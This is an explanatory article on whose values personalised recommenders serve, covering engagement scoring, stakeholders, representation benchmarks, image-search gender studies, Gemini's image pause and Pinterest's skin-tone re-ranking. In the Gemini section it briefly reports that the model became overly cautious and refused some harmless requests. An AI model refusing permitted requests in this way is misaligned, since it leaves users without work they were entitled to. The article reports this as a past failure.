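# Whose values should a personalised recommender serve? Individual taste and social representation

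## What a personalised recommender does and whom it could serve

A recommender is a system that chooses and orders items for a person. Recommenders select the rows of films on Netflix, the posts in a social media feed and the songs in an automatic playlist. Search engines are recommenders too, since they rank results. Most large recommenders are personalised, which means they use data about each user to decide what to show, so two people who open the same service at the same time see different things. The technique goes back to the 1990s, when programmers began to sort messages and music for one person by looking at what similar people had liked.

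A personalised recommender usually ranks highest the items the user seems most likely to click, play or buy. Editors, librarians and broadcasters have long worked to a second standard as well, that a selection should fairly represent the people and views it draws on, including some that a given reader would have skipped. The two standards often lead to the same selection, but when they conflict, somebody has to decide which takes priority.

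### From a catalogue to a short list

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) gives a simplified description of how most commercial systems work. Moderators and automatic filters first remove items that break the platform's rules. When a user opens the app, the system uses quick, rough methods to narrow a catalogue of perhaps billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A slower model then gives each candidate a relevance score, an estimate of how well the item suits this user or query. Finally, many systems re-rank the scored list to meet a further aim, such as keeping one author from filling the screen. Re-ranking can also serve commercial aims, and *E2E-GRec* (2025) lists monetisation as one of its purposes, along with diversity and fairness.

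X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its code, so outsiders can follow these steps in a working system. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) found that, in the 2025 release, the For You feed starts from about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and the rest from accounts the user doesn't follow. According to the notes to X's newer code (X, 2026), the system finds the second group by using one network to turn the user's history into a list of numbers and another to do the same for every post. It then fetches the posts whose numbers most closely match the user's.

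Scoring rests on engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, saves, likes and viewing time. For each candidate post, X's model predicts the probability of 15 reactions, among them a like, a reply, a repost and a block. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights. The owner chooses the weights. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reports that X's earlier formula gave a reply a weight of 13.5 and a like 0.5, and that the weights X published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5.0. Suppose one post has a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply, and a milder one has a 30 per cent chance of a like and a 0.1 per cent chance of a reply. Under the old weights, the first scores 0.185 and the second about 0.164.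 With the reply weight at 5.0 and the like weight unchanged, the scores become 0.100 and 0.155, so the milder post now ranks higher even though the user and the posts are the same.

Some companies are now giving up the staged design. *GR-LLMs* (2025) reports that the OneRec system replaced all the stages with a single model, and *TGR* (2026), from Tencent, describes an industry-wide move towards models that generate the list as a whole. Such a system may have no separate last step at which to adjust who appears. Any aim beyond predicted engagement would have to be built in through training or enforced by a rule that checks the output.

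### Whose interests can count

*De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) names six kinds of party with a stake in a recommender. Consumers receive the recommendations. Providers are the people or organisations behind the recommended items, such as artists, job candidates and publishers. People upstream of the providers also have a stake, such as a songwriter who earns a royalty when the service plays someone else's recording of their song. So do people downstream of the consumers, such as children whose teacher picked a book from a recommended list. The organisation that runs the system has its own goals. Third parties don't interact with the system but still have an interest in it, such as a government agency that polices discrimination in hiring.

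That list includes the user once but should probably include them twice, because what people seem to want, judging by their behaviour, can differ from what they say they want. Viewing time is evidence of the former, called revealed preference, while surveys record the latter, called stated preference. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, illustrates the gap with someone who scrolls past one video and stops at the next for twelve seconds. The log would be the same whether the viewer enjoys such videos, found this one eye-catching but a waste of time, or stopped because a spouse started talking. Brown draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that observed choices alone cannot reveal what people prefer, and on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished wanting something from wanting to want it.

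There is some evidence that the gap is real. Brown cites an experiment in which Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let people set limits on their own phone use that they could not easily override. With no incentive to do so, 78 per cent set binding limits, and the experiment cut screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks. That finding concerns how much people use their phones, and it falls short of showing that the ranking picks the wrong items. Stray and colleagues point out that researchers have found broadcast television addictive in the same sense, and it is not personalised. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) raises a more direct worry, arguing that signals gathered in bulk over-represent fast, emotional reactions, so that a model trained on them learns what people react to more than what they value.

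Asking users what they want has limits. The wording of a question affects the answers, people give answers that make them look good, and users stop responding if a service asks too many questions. Companies therefore often train a model to predict how each user would have answered, so even the stated preferences used in ranking are often estimates. What a person would want on reflection is harder still to observe, and clicks and surveys are both only evidence of it.

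Providers compete directly for places in a recommendation list, because only one item can take the top position. Users do not compete in this way, since a good recommendation for one user takes nothing from another. Exposure, meaning how often and how near the top an item or group appears, also drops faster down the list than relevance does, so a slightly less relevant item can get far less attention because it is ranked lower.

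The wider public includes people who never use the recommender. Stray and colleagues give the example of a recommender that sends crowds to a formerly obscure place, whose residents had no say.

A recommender can also serve its owner. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) takes independent advice to the user as its benchmark and lists fifteen other objectives that might lead a platform to depart from it, including selling sponsored places, promoting the platform's own offers, learning more about the user and keeping the user coming back. Owners seldom advertise these objectives, but Burke and colleagues found a Spotify help page where the company concedes, at the bottom, that the cost of content may influence what it recommends. High engagement often suits the owner, though it is less closely tied to revenue than critics tend to assume, since a subscription service depends more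 on renewals than on clicks.

### Representative of what

Representation means the share of results that each social group, viewpoint or culture receives. A share by itself is neither fair nor unfair. Calling a list representative means comparing its shares with another set of shares, called a reference distribution, and there are several to choose from.

Suppose a film service operates in a country with five official languages. One of them is the mother tongue of 10 per cent of the people, and 2 per cent of the films in the catalogue are in it. A list of fifty recommended films should include one in that language if it is meant to reflect the catalogue, five if it is meant to reflect the population, and ten if each language deserves an equal share. A ministry that wanted to revive the language might ask for fifteen, and would then be comparing the list with an ideal that does not yet exist.

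Each answer has a weakness. Matching the catalogue reproduces whatever kept people from making films in that language, or the service from buying them. Matching the population corrects for this, but somebody must decide whether that means the country, the subscribers or the world. Equal shares depend on how the groups are counted, so if a neighbouring language is split into two dialects, every share drops from a fifth to a sixth. An ideal needs someone with the standing to set it. Under a rival standard that ignores groups, each item should get attention in proportion to how good it is for the user.

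In *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, Chasalow and Levy (2021) trace the word "representative" to the 1890s, when the statistician Anders Kiaer proposed studying a whole nation through an "approximate miniature" of it and some colleagues thought the idea dangerous. People have since used the word for a typical case, for a proportionate match, and for coverage, where every group appears somewhere. A list of recommendations can be representative in one of these senses but not another. Calling a list representative also assumes that someone has sorted people into categories and agreed to treat the members of each as interchangeable. A small selection cannot match a population on every characteristic at once. Five languages, two genders and three regions make thirty combinations, and a row of recommendations may have ten places.

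Outsiders who measure recommenders face the same difficulty. In *What is Media Diversity and Do Recommender Systems Have It?*, Bengani, Stray and Thorburn (2023) collected figures on media diversity for several platforms but found no agreed baseline for judging the figures. They ask readers who dislike the figures what they should be instead.

### A re-ranking example

Suppose a screen has room for three items. Group A has three candidates, with relevance scores of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. Group B has two, at 0.75 and 0.70. Ranking by relevance alone fills the screen with group A, for a total relevance of 2.55.

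An added rule gives an item a bonus of 0.15 if no item from its group is in the list yet. The system picks the item with the highest sum of score and bonus, updates the bonuses and picks again.

| Pick | Best remaining A item | Best remaining B item | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 + 0.15 = 1.05 | 0.75 + 0.15 = 0.90 | A (0.90) |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.75 + 0.15 = 0.90 | B (0.75) |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.70 | A (0.85) |

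The bonus affects which items are chosen but does not count as relevance, so the new total is 0.90 + 0.75 + 0.85 = 2.50. The user loses 0.05, or about 2 per cent. The item that scored 0.80 is no longer shown, so its provider loses all the exposure it had from that item on this screen.

The size of the bonus determines how large a loss in predicted score the designer will accept to include a B item. A bonus below 0.05 changes nothing. Between 0.05 and 0.10, the B item enters in third place, and above 0.10 it enters in second. Even a very large bonus won't bring in a second B item, because the bonus stops applying to group B once one of its items is in the list. *Personalizing Fairness-aware Re-ranking* (2018) proposes a rule of this kind for providers that also adjusts the bonus to how much variety each user seems to tolerate. *Fairness and Diversity in Recommender Systems* (2023) notes the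 same limit, that the boost disappears after a provider's first appearance.

Whether one B item in three is the right number depends on the benchmark. Group B has two of the five candidates, or 40 per cent, and one item in three is the closest a three-item list can get to that share. If the benchmark is equal shares for both groups, one B item and two B items are equally far off. If it is share of the population and group B were a tenth of the population, the original all-A list would be the closer match.

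The calculation also depends on two assumptions. The first is that retrieval returned some B items; if the candidates are all alike, as Bengani and colleagues warn, re-ranking cannot help. The second is that the scores are accurate. Group B's items may score lower partly because few people saw them and so few clicked, in which case the true loss to the user is smaller than 0.05 and might be zero.

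### The case for individual taste

Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of the MIT Media Lab, described the "Daily Me" in *Being Digital* (1995). This newspaper, which a computer would put together for a single reader, became an emblem of the case for serving individual taste. Part of its appeal is autonomy. Adults choose their own books and friends, and a service that follows their taste lets them, rather than an editor, decide what they see. Brown adds that a personalised feed can help people find out who they are, citing the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised she was bisexual after noticing what Netflix and Spotify kept suggesting to her. But Brown also warns that users cannot see why an item appeared. A feed may reflect the neighbourhood someone lives in, and a person who takes it as a description of themselves will then draw the wrong conclusion. Respect for autonomy supports recommendations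 that users would endorse and can control, so it is a weaker defence of ranking by clicks than it first seems.

The argument from welfare has some quantitative support. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) fitted a model to Netflix viewing data and estimated that ranking titles by popularity instead of personalising them would cut engagement by 12 per cent and make viewing less diverse. Most of the gain from recommendations came from matching people with titles, and titles of middling popularity gained the most. The researchers had all worked for Netflix or received money from it, and they measured viewing, not whether people were better off. In a later Netflix experiment, reported in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), better recommendations also raised engagement and moved viewing away from the biggest hits.

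*Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* comes closer to measuring benefit. In its field experiment, a large online retailer randomly showed shoppers either personalised rankings or a uniform list of bestsellers. Shoppers with personalised rankings searched and bought more. The study estimates that consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, rose substantially even though the retailer's algorithm gave some weight to profit. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) points out that the gains were uneven across shoppers.

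All of this is good evidence against showing everybody the same popular things, but much weaker evidence against the mixed list in the worked example, which stays personalised and loses 2 per cent of its relevance. None of these studies tested a list like that.

The remaining argument is distrust of paternalism. If a company adjusts a ranking for the good of society, the company decides what is good for society, and users may never learn about the adjustment. Franck and Peitz list "ideological and social influence" next to "welfare and public interest" among platform objectives, and they stress that users often cannot tell whether an item is prominent because it is relevant, because someone paid for it or because the platform is steering them. An outsider would struggle to tell a civic motive from a political one. This seems more worrying when the reference distribution is an ideal than when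 it is a published count of the catalogue, which anyone with access can check.

### The case for social representation

Stray and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism by arguing that no neutral option exists. Somebody chose the weights and which behaviour to log. Even when a system adds up everyone's clicks, the designer still decides whose preferences count and on what questions. Ranking by engagement therefore does not simply leave people alone. The argument does not establish which reference distribution to use instead. For that, Stray and colleagues turn to processes that involve the people affected, such as user panels and citizens' assemblies.

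People's tastes depend partly on what they have been offered. Someone who has never heard songs in a language cannot show that they like them, and people lower their expectations to fit what is available. Several simulations have produced a loop in which users click, the system narrows its output to match, and the users' tastes narrow in turn. The loop is hard to establish outside simulations, and Stray and colleagues call the causal effect of recommenders on preferences a major open problem.

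A recommender can affect people who neither use it nor sell it. A ranking of job applicants can suit both the employer who reads it and the company that sells it, yet still shut out qualified applicants. The employer's and the company's satisfaction doesn't show that the ranking was fair to those applicants.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the argument from shared knowledge against the Daily Me in *Republic.com* (2001). He argued that citizens of a democracy need to encounter material they would not have chosen, and need enough common experience to argue about the same things. General newspapers and broadcasters provided both almost by accident. Scholars disagree about what kind of diversity a news service should aim for, depending on how they think democracy should work.

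Recognition is a separate issue. In *The Politics of Recognition* (1992), the philosopher Charles Taylor argued that people form their sense of themselves partly from how others see them, so a society harms members of a group when it ignores them or reflects back a demeaning picture of them. Results that leave a group out could do this millions of times a day. The usual objection comes from a long dispute in political theory, recounted by Chasalow and Levy, over how much it matters that representatives resemble the people they represent. A parliament can resemble the population and still serve it badly, and a list can show a group's faces without getting its artists paid or its applicants hired.

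These arguments do not all support the same change. Sunstein's is for showing everyone some of the same items, which a service could do without counting groups. Under Taylor's argument, each group's share of what is shown matters, and so does how the group is portrayed. Each argument also depends on facts that need checking. Stray and colleagues give the example of a news service that wants to make its readers more tolerant by showing them more political variety. This works only if readers now see too little variety and seeing more would make them more tolerant. The evidence on both points is mixed, and some people who encounter opposing views become more opposed to them.

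### The filter bubble

The activist Eli Pariser popularised Sunstein's worry in *The Filter Bubble* (2011). Readers would order the Daily Me for themselves, but Pariser complained that search engines and social networks were now filtering information without people asking for it or seeing it happen, and so isolating them with what they already believed. In one of Pariser's examples, two people searched Google for "BP", and one got investment news while the other got news of the company's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico.

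Later research has found much less isolation than this predicts. Seth Flaxman, Sharad Goel and Justin Rao (2016) studied the browsing of 50,000 active American news readers and found that search and social media added to ideological segregation, but that most news reading came from people visiting mainstream sites directly, often ones that shared their politics. In the studies Stray and colleagues reviewed, personalised news was no less diverse than human editors' selections, and different users received quite similar stories. Social media users read a wider range of sources than non-users, but also more partisan ones.

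Auditors did find that recommendations were concentrated in a few outlets. In one German study, according to Bengani and colleagues, eleven outlets supplied 86 per cent of the articles that Google News recommended over six days. Individual diversity is how varied one person's consumption is, while aggregate diversity is how varied consumption is across all users. Pariser feared a loss of individual diversity, but a service that sends everyone to the same eleven outlets has too little aggregate diversity.

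A personalised feed can also lean the same way politically for everybody. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) used 1,120 synthetic accounts on X during the 2024 US presidential election to compare the For You feed with the chronological feed of followed accounts. The For You feed amplified right-leaning content for accounts of every political type, which is hard to explain if the system gives people their own opinions. It also amplified toxic posts by 80 per cent for left-leaning accounts, but had no significant effect on toxic posts for right-leaning ones. Because the accounts were synthetic, the audit could measure what the feed shows people but not how it affects their beliefs.

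## Image search results for occupations

Researchers have measured both what image search shows people and how it affects their beliefs. Someone who searches Google Images for "engineer" gets a page of photographs that also gives an impression of who engineers are. The query doesn't mention gender, so the search engine could return almost any mix of men and women.

Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, compared the gender mix in image results with the real workforce, then tested which mix people prefer and whether it changes what they believe. They ran four studies with people in the United States, recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They looked only at results without personalisation, so the conflict here is between fair representation of an occupation and the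 preferences of searchers in general, not one user's taste.

### Men and women on the page

Kay and colleagues took their reference distribution from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes women's share of each occupation. They found 96 occupations with an obvious search term and, in July 2013, downloaded the top 100 Google images for each. Three workers labelled the people in every image. Many searches were unusable. "Hairdresser" mostly returned pictures that also showed a client, "dishwasher" returned machines, and "firefighter" returned dark silhouettes whose gender the labellers could not agree on. The remaining 45 occupations had a gender mix similar to that of the Bureau's full list.

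According to a University of Washington summary of the work, the share of women in the image results was within five percentage points of the true share for nearly half of the occupations, including engineers (13 per cent women) and nurse practitioners (86 per cent). Some of the other gaps were large. Women were 11 per cent of the people shown for "CEO" but 27 per cent of American CEOs, and 25 per cent of the authors shown but 56 per cent of actual authors. The results overrepresented women among telemarketers, at 64 per cent of those shown compared with 50 per cent of those in the job.

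Overall, women were slightly underrepresented in the results for the 45 occupations. Kay and colleagues estimated that an occupation that is half women would have about 45 per cent women in its results (95 per cent confidence interval 39 to 48). They also found weaker evidence that the results exaggerated stereotypes, making a mostly male job look even more male (p = 0.06, just short of the usual threshold for significance). The two errors add up in mostly male occupations and roughly cancel out in mostly female ones. They could not tell whether the errors came from Google's ranking or from the web pages it drew on.

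### Which results people preferred

A page of results can have the right number of women and still portray them badly. Kay and colleagues noticed that many of the women pictured as construction workers were models in skimpy costumes, and called this the "sexy construction worker problem". In the second study, they took the top eight images of men and the top eight of women for each occupation and had raters score the people pictured on eight adjectives, including "professional", "competent" and "inappropriate". People of the occupation's majority gender were rated as slightly more professional, competent and trustworthy, and as less provocative. The study could not establish whether the pictures of the minority gender were worse or the raters were harsher on people who did not fit the stereotype.

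The third study used these ratings as a control, because a person who passes over a picture of a female builder may be rejecting a bad picture. Kay and colleagues re-ranked Google's results to make up to seven pages of eight images for each occupation. Some pages showed only men, only women or equal numbers of each. Others matched the gender proportions in Google's results or the Bureau's figures, or reversed them. Each participant saw one page per occupation, picked an image for an imaginary business presentation and rated from 1 to 5 how well the page matched the search term.

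People rated a page of image results higher when it matched the occupation's stereotype, preferring more men for mostly male jobs and more women for mostly female ones. They had no general preference for either gender, and men and women rated the pages similarly. The same pattern held when people chose a single image, even after the researchers controlled for how competent or odd the person in it looked.

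The fitted model puts a size on this. For a female participant (the figures for men did not differ significantly), it gives:

change in log-odds of a higher rating = (−2.255 + 5.321 × women's share of the occupation) × change in women's share of the page

When women hold half the jobs, the bracketed term is about 0.41, which is too small to distinguish from zero. When they hold a quarter, it is −0.92, so each extra woman on the page lowers the expected rating. The term is zero when women hold about 42 per cent of the jobs.

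Participants had a good idea of who does which job, but their ratings don't show that they preferred accurate results. The model is linear, so it could not have detected a preference for the true share of women. For an occupation that is 25 per cent women, it predicts a higher rating for an all-male page than for an accurate one. A search engine that ranked by such ratings could therefore raise its expected rating by removing women even after it had reached the real proportion.

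### What the "7 per cent" effect means

In the fourth study, participants first estimated what percentage of the people in an occupation are women. Questions about the job's prestige, its growth and the education it needs disguised the purpose. Two weeks later they came back, saw one of the manipulated pages, did the image task and answered the same questions again. Their first estimates were good, and the true shares accounted for 72 per cent of the variation in them. The second estimates followed this equation:

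later estimate = 0.074 + 0.803 × earlier estimate + 0.070 × women's share of the page

Kay and colleagues wrote that the page of search results determined about 7 per cent of a person's later opinion. Others have shortened this to a shift of about 7 per cent in people's estimates, as Gleason, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) do in *Perceptions in Pixels*. The figure is the weight given to the percentage of women on the page. If one page has 50 percentage points more women than another, the estimate after it is higher by 0.070 × 50, or 3.5 points. Only a change from all men to all women would move the estimate by 7 points. Participants in Kay and colleagues' study answered immediately after seeing the page, so the study did not show how long the change lasts.

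### Stereotype, reality or balance

Kay and colleagues set out three designs for such a page. The stereotype design accepts or increases the exaggeration, the reality design matches the labour statistics, and the balanced design moves towards equal numbers of men and women. For an occupation that is 25 per cent women, a page of eight images would show two women under the reality design, four under the balanced design, and one or none under the stereotype design. The table applies the two equations above to a person who first guessed the right share, 25 per cent.

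| Design | Women among 8 images | Odds of a higher rating, compared with reality | Later estimate of women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype | 1 | 12% higher | 28.4% |
| Reality | 2 | the same | 29.2% |
| Balanced | 4 | 21% lower | 31.0% |

All three estimates are above 25 per cent because the equation raises low guesses whatever the page shows, so only the differences between rows matter. Compared with the realistic page, the balanced page raises the estimate by less than two percentage points and the stereotyped page lowers it by less than one.

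People will probably rate the stereotype design's page more highly, since it has more of the kind of pictures they tend to choose, but it makes the job look more closed to women than it is. The reality design changes Google's existing results only a little and has a published benchmark, but it reproduces the effects of whatever kept women out of the job. The balanced design removes two more pictures of men from the page, so their photographers and websites lose exposure. Kay and colleagues expected it to lower ratings in the short run, though not by much if the women shown looked as professional as the men. They did not recommend any of the three designs.

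### Whether the conflict would fade

They suggested, drawing on cultivation theory, that the conflict between balance and perceived quality might fade. The theory comes from television research and holds that what people see on screen gradually shapes their beliefs about the real world. If years of balanced pages led people to think of an occupation as less male, they might come to rate balanced pages as highly as stereotyped ones.

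For this to happen, the small effect of one page would have to last and build up, and people's ratings would have to follow their beliefs. Kay and colleagues tested neither. By their figures, if ratings do follow beliefs, extra women on the page stop lowering ratings once people think the occupation is about 42 per cent women. Somebody who correctly believes the figure is 25 per cent would have to raise their estimate by 17 points, and seeing a balanced page instead of a realistic one raises it by 1.75. If their estimate reached 42 per cent while the workforce stayed the same, they would be content with the results because they had been misled about the job.

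The outcome would be better if the pictures helped to change the workforce. *An Image of Society* (2021) gives some support for the first step towards that change, as it found that the mix of people on a results page affected viewers' impressions of an occupation and their sense of whether they would belong in it. These effects still fall far short of a change of career. People might also get used to balanced pages without changing their beliefs about the job, and then the conflict could fade without anyone being misled.

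The influence of these results also depends on how often people see them. Gleason and colleagues collected 54,070 different image queries from 643 Americans. Fewer than 5 per cent were open-ended searches for people, rather than for a named person or a thing, and fashion was by far the largest category among these open-ended searches. Image search alone would therefore change people's views of an occupation slowly, although the same photographs also appear in news stories, adverts and slides.

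### Google's correction and a re-test

Later counts found a similar shortage of women. Pew Research Center (2018) examined over 10,000 images for 105 common occupations. Men were 60 per cent of the people shown, and in most of the jobs women's share of the images was somewhat below their share of the workforce. Women also appeared lower down the page. But Pew's figures don't support the idea that search exaggerates segregation. HR Dive reported that one gender held at least 80 per cent of the posts in 38 per cent of the jobs, but made up at least 80 per cent of the people shown in only 21 per cent of the image searches. Using workforce data from 2020, *An Image of Society* estimated that women were 42 per cent of the results for an occupation where they held half the jobs, little improvement on Kay and colleagues' figures. People of colour were 16 per cent of the results for an occupation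 where they held 22 per cent of the jobs.

In *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?*, Feng and Shah (2022) write that Google shifted the gender mix in its results for "CEO" and some other occupations after the 2015 paper attracted attention. According to a second University of Washington news release, Google claimed to have fixed the problem. Feng and Shah suspected that the fix applied only to particular queries. They searched for ten occupations, with and without the words "United States", and collected up to 200 images per query from Google, Baidu (China), Naver (South Korea) and Yandex (Russia).

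The query "CEO" returned a gender mix close to the labour statistics, but "CEO United States" returned almost all men near the top. Results also differed noticeably between "CEO" and its synonym "chief executive officer". The American figures were arguably a better benchmark for the longer query, since somebody who types only "CEO" might be thinking of the whole world. All four search engines changed their gender mix when Feng and Shah added the country. These differences are good evidence that nobody had applied a general rule. They also fit the finding of little overall improvement, because a company can fix a well-known query and leave the rest unchanged.

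Feng and Shah then tried three general rules for re-ranking. The first swaps images at random. The second does too, but tends to leave the most relevant images in place. The third, called fairness-greedy, requires the true share of women in the occupation and the gender of the person in each image. It keeps the first image, then fills each later position with the next image of whichever gender is furthest below its true share so far. If the occupation is 25 per cent women and the first image shows a man, the rule puts a woman second and men third and fourth. By the eighth image it has placed two women, as in the reality design.

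The third rule, fairness-greedy, worked much better. On Feng and Shah's measure of distance from the labour statistics, where zero is a perfect match, "CEO United States" started at 0.172. Random swapping reduced it to 0.144 at best, and fairness-greedy to 0.021. For "truck driver United States", where the original results were already close, heavy random swapping increased the distance from 0.056 to 0.088, while fairness-greedy cut it to 0.007. The drawback is that fairness-greedy needs gender labels based on appearance. Feng and Shah tried five commercial and open-source labelling programs and found only one acceptable, and they still needed human labellers when too few of the images for a search had a detectable face. They measured the gender mix of the new pages but did not ask anyone to rate them, so their study doesn't show how much users would mind the changes.

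### Pictures compared with text

The largest of these studies is *Online images amplify gender bias*, published in *Nature* by Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024). In August 2020, they collected the top 100 Google images for each of 3,495 social categories, from "doctor" to "neighbour". They used new Google accounts with no history, so their results, like those of Kay and colleagues, were not personalised. They scored each category from −1 (everyone shown is a woman) to 1 (everyone shown is a man).

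Across the 685 occupations that could be matched with official statistics, women made up about 42.5 per cent of the faces in images for the average occupation and 46 per cent of its workers (scores of 0.15 and 0.08, where zero is an even balance). News text about the same occupations averaged zero, which is more balanced than the workforce. The comparison with news text is less secure because the text score doesn't count people. It measures how closely a job title is associated with words such as "he" and "she".

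The researchers then ran an experiment that 423 Americans completed. Some searched Google Images for pictures of 22 occupations, others searched Google News for descriptions of them, and a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Everyone then rated which gender they associated with each occupation. On a scale from 0 to 1, these associations were 0.06 stronger in the image group than in either of the others, and the text group hardly differed from the control group. Three days later, on a test of how quickly people link men with science and women with the liberal arts, only the image group still showed a stronger bias than the control group. Guilbeault and colleagues call this last result suggestive, since psychologists dispute the test's reliability. It is some sign that the effects can last for days, but little evidence about effects over years, which are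 the concern of cultivation theory.

Why Google's images lean towards men is still unclear. Guilbeault told Stanford Graduate School of Business that there are more pictures of men online, but plenty of both men and women for every occupation in the study. If so, a search engine would usually have enough images of both to re-rank its results.

The effect on beliefs seems to be larger when people know little about the job. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, showed 130 Americans image results for four obscure trades, including "peruker", an old word for a wigmaker. Some pages had nine men for each woman and others had equal numbers. After the balanced pages, participants named a woman as the more typical member of the trade 58 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent after the male-dominated pages. The balanced pages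 also made them more likely to choose a female applicant over a male one. The hiring decisions were imaginary and made straight after participants saw the images, and hardly anyone still practises these trades. Still, the contrast with Kay and colleagues makes sense, because people who already have a good idea of who becomes a nurse have less to learn from eight photographs.

### Members of parliament

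The most recent audit, *The Prevalence and Consequences of Women's Algorithmic Underrepresentation* (Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova, 2026), covers a single occupation, member of parliament. It searched Google Images in August 2023 for members of 84 parliamentary chambers in 56 countries, using the local language and a local internet address, and adding the word "person" so that Google would return people instead of buildings. Women's average share of the results was 29.2 per cent for lower chambers and 28.1 per cent for upper ones, far below half but slightly above their 26.7 per cent share of parliamentary seats worldwide. Relative to their share of seats in each chamber, women were underrepresented in the results for 20 chambers, including the US Senate, and overrepresented for 21. For the rest, the difference was not significant. A second audit in March 2024, with 11 countries and many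 more images, again found that parliaments with more women had more women in their search results.

Rohrbach and colleagues call women absolutely underrepresented if they are less than half of the people shown, and relatively underrepresented if their share of the people shown is smaller than their share of the chamber. On average, Google's results show absolute underrepresentation everywhere, but mostly not relative underrepresentation. Choosing between these benchmarks means choosing whether results should be balanced or reflect reality. The researchers lean towards correcting the imbalance in politics, where who appears may affect who stands for office, but they warn against requiring equal shares in every search.

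Rohrbach and colleagues also tested the effect of a skewed page. They showed about 600 people in the United States and Britain a mock results page for their own country's lower chamber, with either equal numbers of men and women or nine men for each woman. Those who saw the skewed page underestimated women's share of the chamber by about 11 percentage points, while those who saw the balanced page were close to right on average. The share of women shown differed by about 40 points between the two pages, so each point moved the estimate by more than a quarter of a point, roughly four times the effect Kay and colleagues found. The larger effect may be partly because participants had to look at the page for at least 20 seconds. Rohrbach and colleagues acknowledge that the skewed page was far more extreme than Google's average results, and the audits suggest that real pages are seldom so skewed.

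### Generated images and the Gemini pause

People can now generate a picture of a nurse instead of searching for one, and audits of AI image generators have found larger errors than in search. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) compared two generators with Finnish job statistics. Ideogram's images roughly matched the statistics, but OpenAI's DALL·E 3 showed women in only 3 per cent of its images for gender-balanced occupations, and in fewer than half of those for occupations where over 90 per cent of workers are women. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) found that 93 per cent of images for stereotypically male professions showed men. The study used an even split as its baseline, so this result doesn't show how far the images departed from the real workforce.

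A developer can correct such a lean by training or instructing the model to vary the people it draws. Google did this with Gemini, its AI assistant, but in February 2024 the correction produced historically inaccurate images. Users who asked for German soldiers of 1943 got some who were Black or Asian, and a request for a US senator from the 1800s produced women of colour, although no woman sat in the Senate until 1922. Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people. The next day, in a statement headed "Gemini image generation got it wrong", the company explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

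For a request such as "a nurse", the balanced design is at least defensible, because the words leave the person's gender and race open. For a German soldier of 1943, the right reference distribution is the historical one, so a varied set of faces is a mistake. The same rule would have done less damage in a search engine, which can only re-rank existing pictures, whereas a generator can create any picture the rule requires. Google made a similar distinction in its statement, saying that someone who asks for football players may well want a range of people, but someone who asks for a particular kind of person, or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what they asked for. Any such rule therefore needs a way to decide which requests it applies to, a problem that Pinterest also had to solve for its search results.

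## Skin tones in Pinterest's fashion results

Pinterest is a service for finding and saving pictures, which the company calls Pins. People use it to plan outfits, haircuts, weddings and kitchens. By 2023 it had more than 460 million monthly users and over 11 billion Pins. When a user clicks on a Pin, the service shows a page of similar ones called Related Pins, which is the screen people use most.

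For years, the people in Pinterest's fashion and beauty results were mostly light-skinned. Since 2020, Pinterest has gradually re-ranked those results to show a wider range of skin tones near the top. The audits of Google Images examined results without personalisation, but Pinterest adapts its results to each user, so representation could conflict with an individual's taste as well as the average searcher's.

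### Why light-skinned models led to more light-skinned models

When someone clicks on a photograph of a model in a yellow summer dress, a system that matches pictures by appearance looks for similar colours, patterns and composition. The model's skin is part of the picture, so the closest matches tend to show yellow dresses on people of the same skin tone, even if the user only cared about the dress. *Designing Inclusive Platforms* (2025) found that after a click on a picture in the lightest of Pinterest's four skin tone ranges, most of the suggestions were in the lightest range too. The pattern was much the same for the middle ranges, but people who clicked on pictures in the darkest range got a more even mix.

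Omar Seyal, then Pinterest's head of discovery product, described another cause in a 2018 interview for Quartz's article *Pinterest introduces filter by skin tone to make its search more inclusive*. Search engines learn from what people click after a search, a process Seyal compared to a "popular vote". If most people who search for "women's hairstyles" click on pictures of white women, those pictures rank higher for everyone, including people who wanted something else.

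The likely effect of a correction on users depends on what caused the skew. Visual matching can fill a page with light-skinned models even if nobody prefers them, so correcting it might not make the results any worse for users. When the skew comes from what most people clicked, a correction moves the results away from those choices.

### A filter and a varied default

According to LBB's *Inspiration without judgement*, two interns suggested in 2017 that people should be able to search by skin tone. Users were already trying to do this. Nearly 60 per cent of the top 100 skin-related search terms named a tone, such as "dark skin" or "pale skin", according to a company statement reprinted by Netimperative. In April 2018 Pinterest began testing a filter for hair and make-up searches that shows only pictures matching the range of skin tones the user picks. VentureBeat's *Pinterest can now filter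 beauty tips results by skin tone* reported that the filter appeared only for a preset list of queries, and that the company promised not to store the choice or use it to target adverts. Seyal expected the filter to reduce engagement and was surprised when engagement rose.

A filter follows a stated preference and doesn't change other people's results. But only people whom the default results leave out have to ask, and they have to do it every time. *Designing Inclusive Platforms* opens with a complaint from a 17-year-old user who had to type "black" to see people of colour. Because the majority still sees the same results, a filter also does little to address Charles Taylor's worry about recognition.

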